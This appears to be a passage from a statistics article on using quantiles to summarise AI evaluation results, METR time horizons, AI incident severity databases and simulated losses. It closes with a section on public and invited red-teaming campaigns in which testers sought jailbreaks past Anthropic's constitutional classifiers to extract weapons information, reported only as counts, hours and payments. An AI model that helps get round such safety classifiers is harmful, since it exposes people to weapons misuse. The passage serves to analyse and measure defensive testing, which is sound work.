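This gives about 50 observations for a factor of 2, 150 for a factor of 1.5 and 490 for a factor of 1.25. For a lognormal with half the standard deviation on the log scale, each number is a quarter as large.

Comparing two models takes more data. With 30 observations per model, one sample median must be about 3.6 times the other before the interval for their ratio excludes 1. If one model's true median is 1.5 times the other's, the analyst needs about 600 observations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

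The variance of Bowley skewness for this distribution, calculated earlier, was 1.30/n. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 × √(1.30/n) = 2.24/√n, which is ±0.41 at 30 observations, ±0.22 at 100 and ±0.11 at 400.

A heavier tail does not widen this interval the way it widens an interval for a loss, because Bowley skewness has no units and always lies between −1 and 1. With 30 observations, the same calculation gives a margin of ±0.47 for a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1, ±0.49 for a normal distribution and ±0.56 for the Cauchy. *Inference for quantile measures of skewness* derives the Cauchy figure from a total width of 1.96 × π/√n.

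Detecting skewness takes fewer observations than the 500 to 950 needed for a margin of ±0.1. If the density is known, the interval has an 80% chance of excluding zero with about 130 observations from a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, or about 200 from an exponential. Having to estimate the density widens the intervals, so these numbers are minimums.

Tail-weight ratios need the most data. Staudte's formula for the sample size is

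n = (1.96 × w / target relative width)²,

where w is twice the standard error of the ratio, multiplied by √n and divided by the ratio itself. Apart from skewed versions of the Student t distribution, which Staudte excluded, the largest w in the study was 4.652, for the Pareto with a tail index of 2. A total width of 20% of the ratio, or about 10% on each side, therefore requires (1.96 × 4.652/0.2)² = 2,079 observations.

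Some distributions need more observations than that. The formula gives 815 for normal data, but about 3,300 for the skewed Cauchy that Staudte left out. The lognormal used for the 30 losses, which was not among the distributions studied, has a w of 6.69 and needs about 4,300.

The table below applies these calculations to that lognormal distribution. Except for Bowley skewness, each entry is the factor by which the 95% interval extends above and below the estimate. The last column gives the number of observations needed for a factor of 1.25, or for a margin of ±0.1 for Bowley skewness. All figures assume independent observations and a known density, so the real intervals will be wider, especially in the first two columns. Q(0.95) has no entry at 30 observations because a distribution-free upper bound requires at least 59.

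| Measure | n = 30 | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.45 | 1.63 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 490 |
| IQR | 2.79 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 630 |
| Q(0.95) | none | 2.29 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 1,380 |
| Tail-weight ratio | 3.31 | 1.93 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 860 |
| Bowley skewness | ±0.41 | ±0.22 | ±0.11 | ±0.07 | 500 |

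## Which AI evaluation scores suit quantile summaries?

Whether quantiles are useful depends first on what the evaluation records. The sample sizes above are for quantities that can take many values, such as losses. Many AI evaluations record only whether a model passed or failed, and the median of such results is uninformative however large the sample.

| What the evaluation records | Can it have a heavy tail? | Suitable summary |
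|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail per question | No | Proportion of passes |
| A score with fixed limits, such as 0 to 100 | No, but it can be skewed | Mean, with quantiles to show the spread |
| A success rate per question, from repeated runs | No | Quantiles, after a correction for noise |
| Time, tokens or cost per task | Yes | Median and other quantiles, plus the mean if someone must pay the total |

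### Passes, failures and bounded scores

If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the median, IQR and Bowley skewness together show only which quarter of the scale from 0 to 1 contains p, the model's probability of passing. The median is 0 if p is at most one half, and 1 otherwise. The IQR is 1 if p is between a quarter and three quarters, and 0 otherwise. Within that middle range, Bowley skewness is 1 when p is below one half and −1 when it is above. A model that passes 30% of the time therefore gets the same summaries as one that passes 49% of the time. The proportion of passes distinguishes them, and a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval gives its margin of error.

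Scores between 0 and 100 can be very skewed, but no single answer can move the mean of n scores by more than 100/n points. The mean is therefore a sound summary, and quantiles add information about the spread. A mean of 70 may come from answers that all score about 70, or from 70% scoring 100 and the rest scoring 0. Both quartiles are near 70 in the first case, and they are 0 and 100 in the second.

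### Times, tokens and costs

Completion times have no natural upper limit. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, times software engineers on the same tasks that it gives to AI systems. It combines the successful times for each task with a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms. METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. If the times for a task are lognormal and about four people attempt it, that gap implies that the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of roughly 0.8.

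A reanalysis of METR's data points to a similar spread. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's results by a factor of 2.3, or about e^0.8.

This is much less extreme than the distribution behind the 30 losses. With a log standard deviation of 0.8, the mean is about 40% above the median, and the slowest 1% of attempts account for about 6% of the total time, compared with 37% for the losses. The human times are clearly skewed, but they are weak evidence of a very heavy tail. They may also understate the tail, because METR leaves out failed attempts, and some of those people might have needed much longer. METR excludes them because people often failed for unrelated reasons. METR expresses the abilities of AI models in human working time, and these estimates rose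 by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler took the failures into account.

A median can include unfinished attempts without anyone having to guess how long they would have taken. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 5 hours and a fourth gives up after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.1 hours. If the fourth person would have needed more than 8 hours, the median of all four times is 4 hours, regardless of how much longer that person would have taken. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that stops when it reaches a limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) or on cost, as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the limit.

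Pooling different tasks can also produce a long tail. According to METR, the lengths of its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. If an agent's cost is proportional to task length and the lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the mean cost is about 11 times the median, and the longest tenth of the tasks account for 60% of the total cost. But the evaluators created this spread when they chose the tasks, so it doesn't show how costs vary in ordinary use. Separate summaries for short and long tasks would be more informative.

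Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, had a similar problem with video-game scores. They often divide a program's score by a human's, and a few games with very large ratios can dominate the mean. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median does, so it usually varies less between samples.

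Dropping seven values from each end of the 30 losses gives an interquartile mean of 136, compared with a median of 100 and a mean of 551. Like the median, it ignores the largest losses. It is also unsuitable for single pass-or-fail results, because it is 0 for any model that passes less than a quarter of the time and 1 for any that passes more than three quarters. The software library rliable helped make the interquartile mean common in reinforcement learning. Some later work, such as Lehmann and Paromau's on repeated training runs, reports quantiles directly.

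### Success rates from repeated runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Running each question k times turns its passes and failures into a success rate, and quantiles can describe how these rates vary between questions.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models 50 times on every question in four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most success rates were near 0 or 1. On three benchmarks that demand more reasoning, the rates were spread across the whole range, a difference that an average would not show.

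The quantile measures can still be a poor fit when many questions are too hard. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran one agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in none of the runs, 35 in some and 10 in all of them. It succeeded in 200 of the 1,024 runs, or 19.5%.

The lower quartile and the median of these success rates are both 0, and the upper quartile falls among the 35 mixed tasks. Bowley skewness is therefore 1, whatever the upper quartile is. The three counts are more useful, especially with the average success rate of 43% on the mixed tasks.

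For a quantile interval, these data contain 128 observations, one per task, not 1,024, because runs of the same task resemble one another. The exact 95% interval for the median is X(53) to X(76), both 0. This interval is for the success rate observed in eight runs, not the agent's true success rate. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time fails all eight runs with probability 0.95^8 = 0.66.

### Correcting for noise

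With only a few runs per question, the observed rates are noisy. The standard error of a success rate is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true rate and k is the number of runs, so it is 0.16 for 10 runs at a true rate of 0.5. If every question had a true rate of 0.5, the true IQR would be 0, but the observed rates would have quartiles of 0.4 and 0.6. Adding more questions wouldn't help, since each new rate would be just as noisy.

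Real questions differ in difficulty, so suppose instead that the true rates follow a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 4. This distribution is symmetric with a single peak at 0.5, and its quartiles are 0.38 and 0.62, so the true IQR is 0.24. After 10 runs per question, the observed quartiles are 0.3 and 0.7, so the observed IQR is 0.4. As the number of questions grew, an exact interval from the observed rates would narrow around 0.4 and eventually exclude the true value almost every time.

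The variance of the observed rates is the variance of the true rates plus the average noise variance, so the correction subtracts the average noise variance. For a question with observed rate r over k samples, an unbiased estimate of the noise variance is r(1 − r)/(k − 1). In the example, subtracting the average noise variance of 0.022 from the observed variance of 0.050 leaves 0.028 for the true rates, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.17.

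There are two simple ways to compute a corrected IQR from the corrected variance. One is to multiply each observed rate's distance from the mean by the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.75, which reduces the IQR from 0.40 to 0.30. That IQR is still too wide, because rates from 10 runs can take only 11 values. The other is to choose the beta distribution that has the observed mean m and the corrected variance v. Its parameters add up to m(1 − m)/v − 1, and the first is m times that sum. In the example this recovers the true IQR of 0.24, but only because the true rates follow a beta distribution.

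Either correction gives up the distribution-free guarantee. A bootstrap can give an approximate interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its runs, and repeating the correction on every resample. Running each question more times is safer than applying a correction. With 50 runs in the example, the observed standard deviation would be only 8% too large, compared with 34% for 10 runs.

The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report a standard error for Ministral 8B on 756 reasoning questions, which implies that the model's true success rates have a standard deviation of about 0.23 across questions. The observed rates would have a standard deviation of 0.27 with ten runs per question and 0.5 with a single run.

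The noise is much smaller for the 128 coding tasks, most of which the agent always or never solves. The variance between runs of the same task is only 34% of what a simple binomial formula would predict. With eight runs, the observed standard deviation is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.32. *Contain, Conform, Compare* also ran the tasks in two sessions of four runs each. The correlation between the tasks' results in the two sessions was 0.92, close to the 0.89 that the variance calculation predicts.

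Low success rates can also come from faulty questions. Zhang and colleagues picked out 18 GSM8K problems that a large model almost always got wrong while giving fairly consistent answers. They found that 44% were mislabelled or ambiguous. Anyone who reports a low quantile of success rates should therefore read the questions that produced it.

### Quantiles over prompt wordings

The wording of a prompt also affects a model's score. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Within a subject, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 percentage points for most models. They suggested using the median to measure typical performance and Q(0.05) to measure what a user with no skill in prompting might get.

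Running every question with every template is expensive, so the PromptEval method uses only a small fraction of the combinations. With 200 answers spread evenly over 100 templates, each template has only two, so its raw success rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Quantiles of these rates would be useless for the reason given above.

PromptEval therefore shares information between templates. In its simplest version, the probability of a right answer is

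1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a measures how good the template is and b how hard the question is. The method estimates these values from the available answers, predicts the missing ones and then computes a score for each template. More advanced versions estimate a from features of the template's text.

Across three benchmarks, the versions with text features estimated the median accurately from 200 answers, about 1% of the full set. Extreme quantiles were usually hard to estimate and needed more answers. Simple averaging without a model did much worse throughout.

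The method needs fewer answers because it assumes a formula, so 200 answers are not enough for a distribution-free interval. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that, if the formula is correct, their estimates approach the true quantiles as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but the proof doesn't give a margin of error at 200 answers. The quantiles also describe a fixed pool of templates, which may differ from what users type.

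The choice of questions matters in the same way. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results were correlated across questions. Giving the questions different weights shifted scores by up to 10% and moved some models by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. A quantile over questions is at least as sensitive to these choices. If a benchmark's designers add enough easy questions, they can raise the median success rate without any change in the model.

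### When a high average hides unreliable answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

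Part of this fall would occur even if every question were equally hard for the model, because a model with a 97% chance of success on each question would get four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The pattern of errors is better evidence that averages hide poor cases, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. But the failure rates don't apply to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had already failed.

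The median and quartiles would hide these failures even more than the mean does. If the mean success rate is 97%, the lower quartile must be at least 88%, because if a quarter of the questions had failure rates above 12%, the overall failure rate would exceed 3%. Similarly, the median must be at least 94%. But Q(0.05) could be as low as 40%. For a reliable model, only quantiles near the bad end can reveal the questions it often fails.

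### Why a time horizon is not a median

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It resembles a median but is calculated quite differently. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and in January 2026 METR described the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

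As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the calculation fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t. In the original version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times per task.

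If β is 0.6 and the horizon is 60 minutes, the curve gives an 80% chance of success at about 12 minutes and a 14% chance at 8 hours. The 50% in the definition is the probability of success at one task length, not the share of tasks that are shorter or scores that are lower. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks, the median success rate over all tasks would rise, but the horizon would stay about the same as long as the curve had the right shape.

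There are no ranked observations from which to build an exact interval for the horizon. One could treat the horizon as the median of a hypothetical distribution of the longest task the system can manage on each attempt, but nobody observes these maximum lengths.

The horizon also depends on results far from the 50% point. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. Its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every two-to-four-hour task, which pulled the whole fitted curve down. Distant values don't shift a sample median in this way.

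Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems in their analysis. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To account for the similarity of repeated runs, one of their models treats each AI system's success rate on each task as a draw from a beta distribution.

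METR bootstraps its confidence intervals, which become very wide when few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found that these intervals should be about 14% wider to reflect uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time was more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

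A horizon at 99% reliability would be more relevant to tasks where failure has serious consequences, but METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Wilks's rule requires almost the same number, 299. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would never reach 99%, and its estimated horizon would be zero.

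## What can quantiles say about the severity of AI incidents?

Most public records of AI incidents come from the news, so the median severity in a database can describe only the reported incidents, however large the sample. Most databases also rate severity in a few ordered levels. The median can be used with such ratings, but the IQR and Bowley skewness can't, because they require subtracting one level from another.

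### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of alleged harms and near misses. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other reports, and editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor in which language models sort clusters of news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD monitor also held 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm.

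Severity ratings are less complete than the counts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 AIID incidents had labels from a detailed harm taxonomy developed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model rates each event's severity from three news articles when the event enters the collection.

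The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covers the AIID more fully. A language model rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A rating of 1 also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

These ratings contain errors that a confidence interval does not account for. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks of an early version of the tool that about 20% of incidents may be rated one or two points away from a human's rating. The MIT team now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

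### Ordered levels have no distances

A severity scale puts harms in order, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Suppose that 100 incidents have these ratings:

| Level | Incidents | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 30 | 30 |
| 2 Minor | 30 | 60 |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 70 |
| 4 Severe | 20 | 90 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 10 | 100 |

The lower quartile is Negligible, the median is Minor and the upper quartile is Severe. These statements use only the order of the levels. The IQR and Bowley skewness subtract one level's code from another's, so they depend on how the analyst spaces the codes:

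| Codes for the five levels | Median | IQR | Bowley skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Minor | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Minor | 5 | −0.20 |
| 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million, 100 million | Minor | 999,999 | 0.9998 |

The second coding might suit someone who thinks the largest step is from no real harm to some harm. The third resembles the money scale that MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave experts in a survey about AI risks. On that scale, a Minor financial loss is $10,000 to $1 million, a Substantial loss $1 million to $100 million, and a Severe loss $100 million to $10 billion. The first coding treats each hundredfold increase as one step, while the third roughly follows the dollars. Both are defensible, so the skewness of the ratings has no single value.

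The exact interval for the median does not have this problem. With 100 independent ratings, it runs from X(40) to X(61), here from Minor to Substantial, and has at least 96.5% coverage however the levels are coded. An analyst can also report the quartiles as named levels instead of subtracting one from the other.

Different kinds of harm need separate summaries. On the survey's scale, a Substantial physical harm is 1 to 99 deaths, and a Substantial privacy harm is a breach affecting up to a million people. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing across categories, so a median that pools the categories would have no clear meaning.

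### When most incidents have the lowest rating

When more than half of the incidents cost nothing, the median loss is zero, whether the others cost $10 each or $10 million each.

The MIT data have this problem, although most ratings are 1 rather than 0. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the tracker, with ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1. The median and both quartiles are therefore 1, the IQR is 0 and Bowley skewness is undefined.

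The share of incidents at or above a chosen level is more useful than a quantile. Ten of the 1,498 incidents (0.7%) have the top rating for direct financial harm. If the incidents were independent draws, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for this share would be about 0.3% to 1.2%. But the top financial rating on the survey's scale means a loss of at least $100 billion, and it is hard to believe that ten reported incidents each caused a loss that large. Either the tracker used different money bands for these ratings or some of the ratings are wrong, and the interval doesn't account for either possibility.

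An analyst can report the share of incidents that caused any financial loss and the median loss among those incidents. Incidents without a loss then don't lower the median, but a reader needs both numbers.

### Two attempts to rank harms by severity

Giudici, Vei and various colleagues have looked for a single number that summarises ordered ratings. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, proposed a score called AIH, which is the area under a curve that plots severity rank against the cumulative share of cases. For M levels the area works out as

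AIH = (average rank − 1/2) / M.

AIH ignores any numbers an analyst assigns to the levels, but it averages their ranks, which amounts to spacing the levels equally. It therefore uses more than the order of the levels, contrary to how Vei and colleagues present it. For example, AIH is the same whether half the cases are at level 1 and half at level 5, or every case is at level 3.

They applied the score to 816 expert annotations of incidents from another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. Severity there depended on which of nine groups of people was harmed, ranked from artists (lowest) to the general public (highest), and not on how badly anyone was hurt. An injury to a worker therefore counted as less severe than a small financial loss to the general public. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

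Vei and colleagues call this order of groups illustrative, and they also tested others. Up to five random swaps in the order barely changed the ranking of harms. But when they allowed any order, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so the result depends heavily on a judgement about whose harm matters most. The close agreement between AIH and an older measure, the Criticality Index, adds no evidence, although they cite it as support, because their formula guarantees it by making each measure a linear function of the other.

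Giudici and colleagues (2026) examined how concentrated the MIT ratings are. Their study builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly people share a total such as income, and on the Gini index, which condenses the curve into one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several variables at once, in this case three ratings of each harm: direct, indirect and inferred from the description of the incident.

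Giudici and colleagues counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 for each kind of harm, which gave a table with five rows (the levels) and three columns (the kinds of harm). Their main index measures how much the rows differ. To compute it, they divide each column by its mean, average the distance between rows over all 25 ordered pairs (including each row with itself), and divide that average by twice the number of columns.

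If every incident had the same rating, one row would be (5, 5, 5) and the other four (0, 0, 0). The distance between the full row and an empty one is 5√3 = 8.66, and 8 of the 25 pairs have that distance. The index is (8 × 8.66/25)/6 = 0.462. It would be the same whether the incidents were all negligible or all catastrophic, because the calculation ignores the order of the levels.

The table compares the index with the AIH scores for direct harm in the same study.

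| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Every incident rated 1 (for comparison) | 0.250 | 0.462 |

Environmental harm is the most concentrated kind of harm because almost every incident has a negligible rating for it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that only one incident had a direct environmental rating above 1. The ranking of all ten kinds of harm by concentration is the reverse of their ranking by direct severity, except that financial harm and differential treatment, which are adjacent in both rankings, appear in the same order in each.

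Giudici and colleagues suggest that the most concentrated harms may deserve a closer look when people set priorities, although they warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity or importance. The suggestion is mistaken for these data because it would favour the kinds of harm that the incidents involved least. The shares of incidents at each level would be easier to interpret than either index.

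### The reporting threshold sets the median

Before a harm appears in a database, someone must detect it, recognise the part AI played, record it and report it. The database's maintainers must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues point out that dramatic events reported in English are the most likely to get through these steps. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news.

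A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution with tail index a, and that a database records only losses above a threshold t. Among the recorded losses,

P(X > x | X > t) = x^(−a) / t^(−a) = (t/x)^a.

Setting this equal to one half gives

recorded median = t × 2^(1/a).

With a = 1, the recorded median is always twice the threshold, so raising a database's threshold tenfold also raises its recorded median tenfold, even if the incidents have not changed.

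The next table applies thresholds to the lognormal distribution behind the 30 losses and to a Pareto distribution with a = 1, rescaled to have the same median. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Threshold | Lognormal: share recorded | Lognormal: recorded median | Pareto: share recorded | Pareto: recorded median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 385 | 50% | 200 |
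| 1,000 | 12% | 2,150 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 16,500 | 0.5% | 20,000 |

If losses were lognormal with a median of $100,000 and only those above $1 million were recorded, the exact confidence interval for the median would narrow around $2.15 million as records accumulated. The interval would be correct for recorded losses but would almost never contain the median of all losses.

Bowley skewness is less sensitive to the threshold in this model. Leaving out losses below a threshold only rescales a Pareto distribution, so the skewness stays at 0.5 for a = 1. For the lognormal, it falls from 0.59 to 0.45 at a threshold of 1 million dollars. But nobody can check from the recorded losses alone which shape the unrecorded ones have.

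Real databases have no sharp threshold. The chance of a report probably rises gradually with the size of the loss, which can make the tail look heavier than it is. If the true index is 1.5 and the chance of a report grows with the square root of the loss, the recorded losses follow a Pareto with index 1 up to the size at which every loss gets reported. An analyst who fitted a Pareto to them might wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite.

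A legal duty to report every incident above a fixed size would at least define the population. If companies complied, an interval could describe all incidents above that size. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses such thresholds alongside voluntary reporting. Existing duties are narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires reports of certain serious incidents, and California requires a few frontier developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. Neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

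### Duplicates, late entries and drift

Database entries may repeat the same incident or discuss a problem in general. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. An exact interval computed from all 77 entries would assume that they were independent observations. Three cases are too few for any bounded 95% interval for the median.

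The duplicates arise partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles about a lawsuit or an investigation are likely to become separate events. If serious incidents attract more of this later coverage, duplicates also raise the median. Suppose the worst fifth of incidents produce five entries each and the others produce one. The worst fifth then account for 56% of the entries, so the median entry describes one of those incidents.

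The AIID also keeps adding old incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that it added between May and July 2026, including one dated 2020 and several from 2023. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the counts for past years keep changing for this reason. The full cost of an incident may also become known only after years in court, so severity data are least complete for the latest year.

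Editors' interests also shape the mix. Fifteen of the 148 additions concern manipulated media in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and searched back through local news. Atherton cautions against reading such clusters as measures of how often harms occur. Media attention also shifts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* found that coverage of some themes was growing while coverage of others declined or came and went. The entries therefore do not meet the intervals' requirement that all draws come from one fixed distribution.

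Even with perfect records, a quantile of severity does not show how many incidents occur. If there are 10 severe and 8 mild incidents in one year and 20 severe and 30 mild ones in the next, the median falls from severe to mild although the number of severe incidents has doubled. A report on trends should therefore also include the number of incidents at each severity level and, ideally, the amount of AI use in each period.

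### Losses in money

Money has a natural scale, so the IQR and Bowley skewness are meaningful for financial losses, but it is hard to find enough loss figures. Seven incident titles in Atherton's list include sums of about $2,000, $13,000, $14,000, £140,000, $200,000, nearly $1 million and $75 million. The median is £140,000, and the largest sum makes up about 98% of the total.

These sums are only weak evidence of a heavy tail. The $75 million is the proceeds of whole scam networks rather than the loss from one incident, and newspapers may be more likely to print large sums. Without the $75 million, the largest remaining sum is still about 70% of the remaining total, but six sums from headlines cannot establish the shape of a distribution.

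Insurance researchers are similarly cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the largest losses per incident appear to be rising, and that the distribution of losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if people do little to control the worst risks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its severity scale with publicly reported losses in related fields, which range from small customer-service disputes to a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. The comparison supports the range of the scale but doesn't show how often AI incidents occur.

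Losses may also occur together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an AI model that many companies rely on. These companies would all suffer losses at once, so a thousand claims from one failure would be closer to one observation than to a thousand.

### A "worst" loss after trimming the worst losses

Because so few losses have been recorded, some analysts simulate them. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) uses value at risk, the finance term for a tail quantile such as Q(0.95). In the paper's example, attackers corrupt the data behind a ranking system. Enríquez chose a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for the number of attacks, the cost per attack and several other inputs, then simulated the annual loss 1,000 times.

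The simulated losses averaged $55,884, with a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879. Enríquez then kept only the losses between those percentiles and reported a worst annual loss of $81,589 at the 95% level, which is lower than the 90th percentile of the original simulation.

The remaining losses cover the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so their 95th percentile is the original distribution's

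0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.86 quantile.

Losses exceeded the stated worst loss in about one simulated year in seven. A normal curve through the 10th and 90th percentiles would put the untrimmed Q(0.95) at about $96,000, so trimming lowered the figure by roughly 15%.

The error is this small because the inputs have fixed maximums. With at most 10 attacks a year and at most $22,000 lost in each, the annual loss cannot exceed $220,000. The same procedure produces a much larger error for a heavy-tailed distribution. For the lognormal behind the 30 losses, it would give about $870,000 instead of the true Q(0.95) of about $2.7 million. It would also discard the worst tenth of losses, which account for 76% of the expected harm, so no reported loss could exceed the original 90th percentile of about $1.3 million.

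Enríquez trimmed the simulated distribution because it was unstable near its ends. Running more simulations would reduce that instability and take little extra computing time. Even with 1,000, the exact 95% interval for Q(0.95) runs from roughly the 937th to the 964th smallest loss, which is precise enough to report without trimming. That interval covers only the randomness of the simulation, and the larger uncertainty is whether the chosen inputs resemble real attacks.

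## Are the samples from costly red-teaming large enough?

The largest red-teaming campaigns record hundreds of thousands of attempts, which would be enough to put upper bounds on very extreme quantiles if the attempts were independent. But they come from a few hundred people at most, and one person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the number of independent observations is far smaller.

### What published campaigns could bound

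Three campaigns tested safeguards in which AI models called classifiers check a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones. Testers looked for jailbreaks, ways of prompting that get around the safeguard, that would give them detailed answers to a fixed list of questions about weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports on a week-long public challenge in February 2025. The research paper behind the post, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier programme for invited testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four systems in turn, and the table includes the last of them.

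| Campaign | Testers | Estimated hours | Attempts | Payments | Highest quantile with a 95% upper bound if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | 339 | 3,700 | 300,000 chats | $55,000 | Q(0.99999) |
| Invited programme | 183 active | 4,720 | 85 valid reports | $95,000 | Q(0.96) |
| Cunningham and colleagues, last system | not given | 1,736 | 198,000 | up to $35,000 per jailbreak | Q(0.99998) |

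The last column uses Wilks's rule, by which the largest of n independent scores bounds Q(p) if p^n is at most 0.05. The payments come to about $15 an hour in the public challenge and $20 in the invited programme, excluding staff time and computing.

The attempts can't all have been independent. Testers made one every 44 seconds on average in the public challenge, and one every 32 seconds in Cunningham and colleagues' campaign. People don't think of new approaches that fast, so most attempts were probably small changes to earlier ones or came from automated tools. If we counted only the testers as independent, with one score each, the public challenge could bound Q(0.991) and the invited programme could bound Q(0.983).

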